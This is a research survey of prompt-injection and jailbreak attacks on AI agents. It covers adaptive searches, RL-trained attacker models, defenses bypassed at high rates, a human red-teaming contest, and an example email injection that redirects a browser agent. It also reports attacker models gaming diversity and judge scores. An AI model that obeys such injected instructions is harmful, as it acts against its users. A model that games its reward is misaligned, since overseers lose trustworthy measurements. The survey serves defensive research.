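Before running new searches against Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 stored prompts with injections optimized against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. These prompts covered other tools, so the figures are not exactly comparable with those in the table, but they say that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness had they stopped there. Although the stored attacks were recent, they were a poor guide to what a fresh search would find. Gemini 2.5 had trained on attacks from the same searches, so the replay mostly measured its resistance to familiar ones.

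Telling the model, after the outside text, not to reveal private information helped more than training alone. This simple warning reduced TAP's success in the calendar scenario to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning is awkward in a real product because users sometimes want an assistant to share their details, for example with an airline. It may also be tailored to this test, in which the attacker always wants a single leak. All the training results are also limited because the team used the same three searches to train and test the model, and it acknowledges that it cannot quantify the protection against other attacks. A human tester with a different idea could have done much better or much worse than TAP.

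### GCG and TAP against agents in 2026

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026), David Hofer, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich tested how well the 2023 methods work on tool-using agents. They chose 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDojo's four simulated settings. They attacked two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and GPT-5, a frontier model at the time. For each pair, they ran every search four times and tried each resulting injection six times. They also tested "universal" attacks, optimized on a set of tasks so that the same wording can serve many goals.

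| Attack | Qwen3-4B, share of attempts | GPT-5, share of attempts | GPT-5, share of task pairs broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one task | 23.0% | under 1% (transferred) | not given |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% (transferred) | not given |
| TAP, one task | 44.6% | 4.5% | about 14% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | 30.0% |

Universal TAP broke nearly a third of the task pairs on GPT-5, although fewer than one attempt in twenty worked. Gemma resisted GCG better than Qwen but was worse at ordinary tasks. The researchers could not run TAP on Gemma because no available software served that model with tool support.

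TAP was also faster, taking 0.6 hours per single-task search compared with 1.5 for GCG. Using gradients helped GCG little here, although access to a model's internals had seemed like its major advantage. In two of the four settings, a version that proposed replacement tokens at random succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen, compared with 25% for the original.

GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B transferred poorly outside that model's family when tested on seven other models. On Qwen3-32B, single-task attacks still succeeded 24.7% of the time and universal ones 36.0%. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both kinds stayed below 2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for universal attacks. An attacker targeting a frontier model therefore has to search against that model, or at least against one closer to it than a small open model. On GPT-5, universal attacks that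 TAP had optimized on three settings never worked in the fourth, the travel agency.

The judge was TAP's weakest part. GPT-5-mini scored each attempt during the search, and the researchers compared its verdicts with AgentDojo's own checks. The judge missed no real successes but produced many false positives. Of the successes it reported, 52.3% were real against Qwen and only 29.4% against GPT-5. Its overall accuracy on GPT-5 was still 85.9%, because most attacks failed and it usually labeled those correctly. The published success rates come from AgentDojo's code, so the judge's errors do not affect them. But the errors often led the search to pursue attacks that did not work, so a better judge could make TAP considerably stronger.

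The strategies that worked on the two targets also differed. Against Qwen, injections that claimed authority and told the agent to drop its current task often succeeded on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored these. The few injections that worked against it looked like ordinary content that belonged in the document, or presented the attacker's action as a step the user's task required. GPT-5 also tended to ask the user for more details, which stopped many attacks. A defender who tested only the blunt attacks that beat Qwen would learn little about GPT-5's remaining weaknesses, and a filter that looks for commands to override instructions would miss the attacks that worked on GPT-5.

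Finally, much depended on the model writing the attacks. Because of its safety training, GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write an injection, or wrote one that included a warning to the target about the injection. Replacing it with GPT-5 as the attacker raised the success rate of universal TAP from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5. The search procedure was identical, so a better attacker model alone can make a method from 2023 several times more effective.

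## October 2025: Twelve defenses fail, and human testers still lead

Google DeepMind's replay of old attacks on Gemini 2.5 was one warning that stored attacks can make a model look safer than it is. A broader warning came in October 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve, with success rates above 90% against most of them. They also ran a contest where more than 500 people attacked models with and without some of the same defenses, and the competitors beat every challenge.

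The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Sander Schulhoff, who had earlier helped run HackAPrompt, organized the contest with Michael Ilie. The team presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

### Why stored attacks and generic searches prove little

Designers had usually tested their defenses either by replaying a fixed set of attack strings or by running an automated search that used little computing power and took no account of how the defense worked.

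Nasr and colleagues think fixed attack sets cause problems even before a defense is tested. Many designers use known attacks to build the defense, for instance as training data, and the small public sets make overfitting likely. In most of machine learning, an overfitted model is still somewhat useful on familiar cases, but an attacker will look for unfamiliar ones. In the researchers' experience, defenses that held attacks to near-zero success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

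DataSentinel, one of the twelve, illustrates the problem with generic searches. It prompts a language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring some outside text. If the model fails to repeat the key, DataSentinel flags the text as an injection. Its designers tested it against GCG, the gradient search from 2023, and some simple adaptive attacks, and reported that it missed almost nothing. But GCG isn't designed to exploit the way DataSentinel works. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker specifically against DataSentinel, and it bypassed the defense in every case.

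Researchers who study image classifiers had already learned this lesson. They tried to protect classifiers by training them on distorted images prepared in advance, but new distortions quickly broke this defense. Searching for new distortions throughout training worked, but only against the kinds of distortion included in the search. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no test can prove a defense robust, and that the most a tester can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

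### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All four of their attack methods follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it worked, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to update its approach. The methods differ mainly in what proposes the text:

- *Gradients*: GCG swaps tokens to make the wanted answer more probable.
- *Reinforcement learning*: a model writes attacks and learns from their scores.
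- *Search*: a model rewrites earlier attempts after reading comments and ratings from a second model, much as in TAP.
- *People* read the target's response and think of something else to try.

These attacks were mostly adaptive in both senses, since they responded to feedback and the researchers often tailored them to the defense. The model trained with reinforcement learning received the description of each defense's method from that defense's paper, and the search had access to a filter's confidence score for whether an input was an attack. Few real attackers would have those scores, so a company's filters would probably do somewhat better in practice than filters did in these tests.

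The researchers also matched their attack methods to each defense. They used search and human attackers on the eight defenses they could test in AgentDojo, reinforcement learning on three others, and both reinforcement learning and gradients on RPO, a prompting defense against jailbreaks. So no single program beat all twelve, and the success rates can't be used to rank the defenses, since the tasks and attackers differed between tests.

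### How each type of defense did

The AgentDojo results are the easiest to compare. Nasr and colleagues used 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from the office, Slack and travel settings. They left out the banking setting because they thought it less realistic. The static attack was AgentDojo's standard wrapper, used once. The search was allowed up to 800 queries per pair and counted as a success if any one of them worked. The benign utility figures are for Gemini.

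| Defense | Benign utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
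| Model Armor filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

(The Protect AI figures leave out some attacker goals that the filter made impossible by accident, which may be why 81% is higher than the figure for no defense.)

*Prompting* defenses add text around the outside content. Spotlighting marks that content as data, and the other method repeats the user's request after it. Debenedetti and colleagues doubted in 2024 that repetition would stop an attacker who knew about it, and they were right. The results were most striking when the researchers added these defenses to Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. With spotlighting, the static attack succeeded 1% of the time and the search 99%. With repetition, the rates were 4% and 99%. GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks much better, especially with spotlighting, though the researchers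 believe that a larger budget would defeat it too.

Training the model to resist attacks did no better. The Meta-SecAlign paper had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case the researchers tried against both StruQ, another model trained to ignore instructions in data, and Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks.

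PIGuard was the hardest filter to beat, but Gemini finished only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% unprotected. PromptGuard had little effect on either ordinary tasks or the attacks. Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having against careless or unskilled attackers.

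*Secret markers* rely on something the attacker supposedly does not know, such as DataSentinel's hidden key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request in place of the user's, and flags a possible injection if the agent makes the same tool calls. On Llama, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about how the defense worked, and 95% of the time when the attacking model had that information.

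The comparison between static and adaptive attacks is a little unfair, because the static attack got one try and the search got hundreds. Could persistence explain the gap? For Meta-SecAlign with spotlighting, the search needed a median of 37 queries to find an attack that worked. If somebody instead repeated a static attack with an average success rate of 1%, they could expect to break at most

$$1 - 0.99^{37} \approx 31\%$$

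of the scenarios in 37 tries. The search had broken about half of them by then, and went on to break nearly all. Persistence probably accounts for part of the gap, but not most of it.

### Combinations and the defenses left out

The researchers mostly tested each defense alone, though a company would normally use several. The Meta-SecAlign results are a partial exception because they combine a trained model with an outside defense. With PIGuard added, attacks succeeded 61% of the time against ordinary Llama and 64% against Meta-SecAlign, so the extra training gave no visible benefit. With MELON, the training lowered the rate from 95% to 84%. Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks also beat several guardrails used together, but their detailed AgentDojo results add at most one outside defense to each model.

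The researchers did not test "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL. These systems fix the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, much like the best defense in the original AgentDojo tests, so most of the chosen attacks were bound to fail. The researchers reasonably objected that such systems suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce utility. But the omission means that the paper doesn't show that every kind of defense fails, since all twelve defenses it tested depend on a model's ability to resist or recognize an attack.

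Later tests fit this distinction. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations meant to keep secrets against more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive attacker. All the defenses that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary application code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This task favors code, because a program can search an answer for a known secret far more easily than it can judge whether an email should be sent. CaMeL recorded no successful attacks in *MetaPI* (2026), although many runs never reached the injections.

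### The human contest

The contest had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, competitors had to get a model to carry out one attacker goal while it worked on one user task from AgentDojo. They typed an injection into a text box, and the organizers' software put it into a tool result. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read the text, then revise the injection and try again. The models had pseudonyms, and competitors did not know whether a defense was active, so they had less information about the defenses than the automated attackers often had.

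A successful injection earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. The shortest one on each challenge also won $200, a prize others could take over by finding a shorter one. The organizers wanted this to keep people looking for new solutions after the first success. To count, an injection had to achieve the attacker's goal and still let the agent finish the user's task. AgentDojo's code checked this, and human judges heard appeals when the code was wrong.

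Most submissions failed. The organizers ran each challenge twice, with and without the defense. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the targets in five of these pairs, with the following shares of successful submissions:

| Defense | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Protect AI filter | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| PromptGuard filter | 9.3% | 23.8% |
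| Spotlighting | 28.8% | 43.7% |

In three of the five cases, people did better against the defended model. The defenses seem unlikely to have helped them. Each pair used only one user task and one attacker goal, and someone who had beaten one version could try the same text on the other. The percentages also depend heavily on who took part. Nasr and colleagues suspect that most submissions came from inexperienced people or from people who submitted the same thing repeatedly. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of a defense and an even worse measure of what a skilled person can do.

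The researchers say that competitors defeated every challenge, yet they list a success rate of 0.0% for GPT-5 both with and without the Protect AI filter. Rounding could explain this if there were only a few successes. Another possible explanation is that the contest also required the agent to finish the user's task, while the main results count any attack that achieved the attacker's goal.

### People against the search

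People and the automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of a model and a defense. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them after 800 queries. People also needed fewer attempts, and the best participant used as few as 50 queries.

This comparison favors people because it sets a crowd against a single run of a program. Up to several hundred competitors attempted each scenario, and the researchers counted a success if any of them managed it. The number of queries also seems to be per person, so 200 people making 50 attempts each would make 10,000 in total, many more than the search had. Nasr and colleagues point out that the search's results varied a lot between runs, so it would probably have done much better with several fresh starts.

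The comparison with individuals is fairer. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69%, which beat two of them and was about two scenarios short of the best, who succeeded in 75%. People also chose how much effort to put into each scenario, so a participant who gave up early on a few might have scored higher by continuing. On this evidence, the search was about as good as a dedicated contestant in October 2025, although a large group of people could still find attacks that it missed.

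Nasr and colleagues nevertheless described people as often the most effective attackers, for reasons beyond the score. They think attacking language models resembles traditional hacking, in which an expert studies one system and writes an attack for it by hand, whereas researchers have strong general-purpose algorithms for attacking image classifiers. A person can work out what a defense assumes and bring in knowledge from elsewhere. Programs also tend to exploit flaws in their own scoring. One attacker trained against StruQ learned to repeat a string many times. This raised its score because language models tend to continue repetitions, so the score was a poor measure of StruQ. When the researchers glanced through the search's successful attacks, they saw no completely new strategy.

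People also contributed a lot to the automated attacks, since the researchers chose which method to use on each defense and how to score its attempts. So the paper is evidence of what attack programs can do when some of the world's most experienced attackers set them up, not of what a developer gets by downloading one.

### What the result means for datasets and testers

A fixed dataset can still reveal a weak defense. If the standard attack succeeds against Gemini 30% of the time, Gemini is vulnerable. But a good score is weak evidence of security. GPT-5 Mini had a perfect score against the static attack with every defense and with none, so a buyer could not use the static test to choose among those defenses. The search then succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

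The case for human testers is separate and concerns people who are actively attacking a system. Once the contest ended, its winning injections became static attacks like any others. The paper gives companies a reason to hire testers or hold their own contests, but much less reason to buy someone else's collection of injections as proof that their products are safe. Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep using human red-teamers and tell them exactly which defenses are in place. They advise academics to spend some time trying to break their own defenses by hand before publishing, and to make it easy for others to try. They say only that people are more successful "at this moment in time", and they consider automated attacks already good enough to be a useful part of testing.

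Adaptive testing has since become the agreed standard, according to *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which quotes a leading developer's warning that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security". But adaptive tests can also make a model look safer than it is. The paper cites an experiment in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not use it enough.

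Newer models are also harder to break than those of 2025. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. In a separate test on AgentDojo scenarios, an adaptive attacker broke Gemini Flash 3.6 in 6 of 80 cases within 25 queries. Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13 queries to break an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eventually broke it in every scenario. The comparison is rough because the attackers were different. Such comparisons are generally difficult because few researchers release attack programs that others can run.

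### Coding assistants that read the defense

If people's main advantage is that they can study a defense and find its assumptions, a program that reads code might be able to do the same. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a paper from the December 2025 NeurIPS workshop *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data*, tested this with coding assistants such as Claude Code. The assistants read the source code of three defenses, found their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks in ordinary language tailored to each defense. The defenses were DRIFT and two of the twelve, DataSentinel and MELON.

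The researchers report that this raised attack success rates "by up to 50–60%". They do not specify in the abstract whether that means percentage points or a relative increase. If an attack used to work 20% of the time, an increase in percentage points would raise that to 70–80%, while a relative increase would raise it to only 30–32%. Nasr and colleagues' results on DataSentinel and MELON make the larger increase plausible but do not settle the question. "Up to" also means that this was the best result, so the typical gain may have been much smaller.

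Even the smaller increase would matter for the value of manual work, because Nasr and colleagues thought people were best at reading a defense and tailoring an attack to it. An assistant with the source code has an advantage over an outsider, but a company testing its own product can always provide the code. In the 2026 paper *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues went further and had a coding agent invent new attack algorithms, which outperformed the existing ones.

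## October 2025 to June 2026: Models trained to write injections

TAP and the search that Nasr and colleagues used generally start from scratch with every new scenario, so anything a run reveals about the target is lost when it ends. Reinforcement learning retains this information because each round of training updates the weights of the model that writes the attacks. That model can therefore learn across hundreds of tasks, and after training, getting another injection takes little more than prompting it.

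Training these models takes many trial injections. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker called RL-Hammer whose training settings imply roughly 100,000 of them.

With that many queries, Nasr and colleagues could have run their search on 125 scenarios, using the maximum of 800 queries on each. Searching is probably better for somebody with a few scenarios to test, while a company that wants thousands of attacks on one model has more reason to train a model to write them.

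### How GRPO scores an attack

RL-Hammer and the two other attackers that academic and industry researchers published by March 2026 all learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The attacker writes a group of candidate injections for the same goal, and software tries each one on the target. In the simplest version, a candidate earns a reward $r$ of 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then compares each candidate with the rest of its group:

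$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

$A$ is called the advantage. Training makes the model more likely to write texts with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one.

Suppose the attacker writes eight candidates and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each success gets $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one succeeds, it gets +2.65. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group.

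That last case is the main obstacle against a well-defended target. If 1% of attempts succeed, about 92% of groups of eight ($0.99^8$) contain no success. Wen and colleagues saw this effect when plain GRPO reached about 60% success against an undefended Llama model but stayed near zero against defended ones.

The reward also depends only on whether the attack worked. If one of the two successes rewords an old trick and the other uses a new strategy, both get +1.73. In practice, training favors the old trick, because the model already writes it more often and so collects more rewards for it. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this narrows the search. Training reinforces the patterns in the few attacks that happened to work, so the attacker's texts become more alike and it stops producing the unusual attempts that might have led to other strategies. Perez and colleagues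 saw the same mode collapse in 2022.

### RL-Hammer

Wen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained an attacker starting from a small Llama model. Early successes were scarce, so they had it attack an easy target and a hard one together, because tricks it learned on the easy target sometimes worked on the hard one. The attacker needed only the result of each attempt on the hard target, not the target's weights or probabilities.

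The main test was InjecAgent, a simplified benchmark in which the agent has just two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. The figures below are shares of 100 test cases.

| Target | Best hand-written attack | RL-Hammer trained on this target | RL-Hammer trained on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 92% | 56% |
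| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 77% | 38% |

For GPT-5, the attacker trained on GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini together. Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer achieved a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but their own results for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are below that. The 72% success rate against GPT-5 is still high, given that the hand-written attacks never succeeded against it.

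Transfer between models varied widely, as the last column shows. An attacker trained on GPT-5-mini succeeded against it 92% of the time but never succeeded against GPT-5. An attacker trained on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign succeeded 99% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version. A developer therefore can't assume that an attacker trained on an older model is still a good test of a newer one, and may have to pay to train another.

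AgentDojo, where the agent has many tools to choose from, was harder. RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 21% and 12% for the better hand-written attack. These numbers understate how well RL-Hammer redirected the agents, because the agents could not always complete the attacker's tasks. Given the same tasks as ordinary user requests, the agents completed them only 63% and 40% of the time.

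The injections were also hard to filter. They read like normal English, so a perplexity filter caught none of them. Two filters built to recognize injections caught 16% and 17%, and a language model acting as a judge caught 85%. Wen and colleagues then also rewarded the attacker for getting past that judge. After that, none of the four filters caught any of the new injections, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

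### AutoInject and PISmith

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, February 2026) describes AutoInject, which deals with rare successes by giving partial credit. A second model compares each candidate with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work. The attacker can then learn even from a group in which every candidate failed.

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a new attacker for each pair of user task and attacker goal, with at most 260 queries. Used this way, AutoInject is closer to a search than to RL-Hammer, since nothing it learns on one pair helps with the next. It requires query access to the agent and feedback on whether the attack worked. In these experiments it also received feedback on whether the agent had finished the user's task. A developer testing its own product would have that information, but an outsider rarely would.

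| Target | Best hand-written attack | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

Claude had an extra filter from Amazon in front of it, which probably lowered its figure.

Some agents did better at the user's task while under attack. GPT-5-nano finished 90% of its tasks with AutoInject's injections present and 80% without them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favored injections that left the user's task intact. Selection probably helped too, because the attacker kept trying until it found an injection with which both the user's task and the attacker's succeeded, so the agent had many chances. Whatever the cause, a user whose task is done has little reason to look for an attack.

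Reinforcement learning mattered mostly on the harder target, GPT-5-nano. On the banking tasks, Chen and colleagues removed both the training and the comparisons, leaving a model that wrote many candidates and kept the best. This version succeeded 90.5% of the time against GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 97.7% for the full method, and 17.4% of the time against GPT-5-nano, compared with 36.6%.

AutoInject's advantage over search is also less clear than it first looks. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, AutoInject reached 42.5% and TAP reached 36.6%. But when Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr later had GPT-5 write TAP's attacks, TAP reached 44.6% on the same model. AutoInject's attacks came from a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, so a fair test would use the same model to write attacks for both methods. Chen and colleagues did this when they compared AutoInject with their own version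 of Nasr and colleagues' search on GPT-5-nano, where AutoInject reached 36.6% and the search reached 13.9%.

PISmith, from Pennsylvania State University, again uses a single attacker for many tasks. Yin and colleagues changed GRPO to push the attacker to vary its texts while successes are rare, and to give those successes extra weight. Like the other two, PISmith only sends text to the target and observes the response.

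PISmith was trained against the smaller Meta-SecAlign on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, then tested on 13 datasets, 12 of them new to it. A single attempt succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer, 11% for TAP and 5% for plain GRPO. Without the push for variety, PISmith's average fell to 9%. It also used fewer queries in total than the search methods. The tests mostly involved answering questions and summarizing, with attacker goals such as getting a phishing link into the answer. GPT-4o-mini decided whether an attack had worked.

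On AgentDojo, where code checks the outcome, PISmith did less well:

| Target | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 64% | 81% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24% | 38% |

The second column is surprisingly low. If attempts were independent, an attacker that succeeds 24% of the time would break $1 - 0.76^{10} \approx 94\%$ of scenarios in ten tries, but PISmith broke only 38%. Some scenarios are harder than others, which could explain the gap, but so could an attacker that writes nearly the same injection ten times.

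After Yin and colleagues added tasks from another agent benchmark to the training set, the figures for GPT-5-nano rose substantially, to 52% and 75%. They attribute the gain to the greater variety of tasks, although the new training set was also larger.

### Can attacks from one model be reused on another?

Chen and colleagues compared how well AutoInject and RL-Hammer transfer, training both on GPT-5-nano. With one fixed attacker goal in the banking setting, AutoInject's injections succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, twice as often as RL-Hammer's, but neither method exceeded 8% on the other three models. In a second test with varied goals, AutoInject's injections succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 1.7% in the first test. The second test had only eight task pairs, and the agents completed far fewer of their users' tasks, so a victim would be more likely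 to notice.

RL-Hammer may have been at a disadvantage here because Chen and colleagues gave it only 3,900 queries, a small fraction of the number Wen and colleagues appear to have used.

One of AutoInject's transferable injections relied on a strange repeated word, and versions of it succeeded on up to 70 task pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues trace the word to examples in the attacker's instructions, so training amplified a word the attacker had already been given, although the injection might look like something no person would have discovered.

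All three groups also attacked a version of Meta-SecAlign, and their success rates varied widely with the test. RL-Hammer succeeded 99% of the time against the large version on InjecAgent, while AutoInject succeeded 21.9% of the time against the same model on some of AgentDojo's hardest tasks. Newer defenses do better. *SecPO* (2026), which trains a model on attacks that change as it learns, reports that the best of three adaptive attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time against its model and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. That is a big improvement, but the twelve defenses of 2025 also looked strong until other researchers attacked them.

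### Rewarding variety

Wen and colleagues noticed that RL-Hammer tended to settle on one pattern and use it for every goal. One training run produced a polite, deferential tone, and another produced a commanding one. The pattern was often just a fixed opening and ending around the attacker's request, so someone could copy it and reuse it without the model. Separate training runs produced some variety, but the injections from any single trained model varied very little.

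They tried to fix this by adding a reward for diversity, which they measured in four ways, including word overlap, similarity of meaning and a language model's rating of how similar the attacks were. That rating fell from 0.96 to almost zero under most of the new rewards, and the attacks still succeeded at least 97% of the time.

When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the attacker had changed capital letters and swapped words to lower the word overlap. It had also put an irrelevant question in front of the same injection to change the measured meaning. The attacks were scored as different even though they used the same strategy.

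This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a trained attacker to produce a dataset. A thousand injections can score well on every standard measure of diversity and still all use the same idea, and a person has to read them to find out. The style scores in OpenAI's 2024 experiments came from similar numerical comparisons, so they also warrant caution. Researchers have since used attacks from RL-Hammer and PISmith to train defenses, where such repetition could matter a great deal.

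### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes a much stronger claim about novelty. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and read email for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train one of its frontier models to attack this agent.

While reasoning about an attack, the attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before committing to a final version. It therefore learns from training across many attacks and from feedback on the current one. Failed drafts are also useful, because the agent's reasoning may show that it nearly complied or reveal what made it suspicious.

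OpenAI does not show outsiders the agent's reasoning, and it hopes this advantage will let it find attacks before criminals do. Human testers normally work without that access, so the results are limited evidence of what they could achieve. A person who could read the agent's reasoning and rehearse freely might also do much better.

According to OpenAI, the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI also reported "novel attack strategies that did not appear in our human red teaming campaign" or in outside reports. If so, the attacker found strategies that people had missed, which is more interesting than a higher success rate.

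OpenAI published only one demonstration as evidence. The attacker puts an email with a hidden injection in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's boss a resignation letter instead. Instructions hidden in an email are the standard example of indirect injection, and OpenAI does not say that this attack used one of the new strategies. It also does not list or count the strategies, or give details of the human campaign, such as how many people took part or how long they had.

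OpenAI was well placed to make the comparison because it had both sets of attacks. It says that a new class of attacks from the automated system led it to retrain the Atlas agent and strengthen the safeguards around it, which suggests that its engineers took the findings seriously. But nobody outside the company could check whether the strategies were new or just old ones reworded. OpenAI didn't publish a proper comparison with human testers until July 2026, and that was for a different attacker, GPT-Red.

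### Self-play

RL-Hammer, AutoInject and PISmith all trained against fixed targets. In self-play, the attacker and defender train against each other at the same time. Once the defender learns to resist a trick, the trick stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. *Active Attacks* uses a related method, periodically retraining the victim so that the attacker looks for new tricks.

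Some researchers have applied this to indirect injection. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) describes training an attacker and an agent together, on the grounds that datasets of hand-made attacks lack variety and leave agents open to new ones. *CoER* (2026) also trains both sides, focusing on adaptive injections. However, the two studies with the most detailed results on attack variety concern jailbreaks.

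The first is Self-RedTeam, which appeared in June 2025. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) presented it at the ICML conference a year later in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. A single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to get it past the defender, or a harmless one to look suspicious, and the defender responds. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

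Liu and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee for a simplified version of the game. Let $r$ be the score of an answer: negative if it is harmful, zero for a plain refusal, and positive if it is safe and useful. The attacker wants a low score and the defender a high one:

$$\min_{\text{attacker}} \; \max_{\text{defender}} \; \mathbb{E}[r]$$

If the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behavior, every answer is safe. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker would use it and keep the defender's average score below zero. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which scores zero, so the two would not be at equilibrium.

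The guarantee is limited because "safe" means that the judge model scores the answer as safe, and because real training doesn't reach an exact equilibrium. Against one of the trained models, 66% of attacks from a method that adapts over several turns of conversation still succeeded, down from 76% before training. Refusing would also be a poor fallback against an injection.

The results on attack variety are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while with self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

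*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found less variety. The study, which Microsoft researchers published in June 2026 and revised in October, used GRPO to train separate attackers and defenders. Its best attacker, which could hold a conversation of up to five turns, jailbroke GPT-4.1 on about 90% of requests. It also succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three smaller models it had not encountered before. Models that had only had their safety training removed did much worse as attackers, so being willing to attack is evidently not enough to make a model good at it.

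But the attacks became repetitive, nearly always presenting the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to the GRPO reward, which favors whatever works and doesn't encourage different strategies. They tried two published remedies, one of which changed almost nothing. The other, modeled on PISmith's method for encouraging variety, led the attacker to sometimes cite a documentary, screenplay or training course instead of a novel, but the underlying idea stayed the same and the success rate fell by about ten percentage points.

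This seems to partly contradict Liu and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that variety also shrank when both sides trained together, but their detailed comparison of remedies used a fixed GPT-4.1 as the target. Liu and colleagues' attacker collapsed against a fixed target too. The studies also used different training methods and measures of variety, so it remains unclear how much self-play helps by itself.

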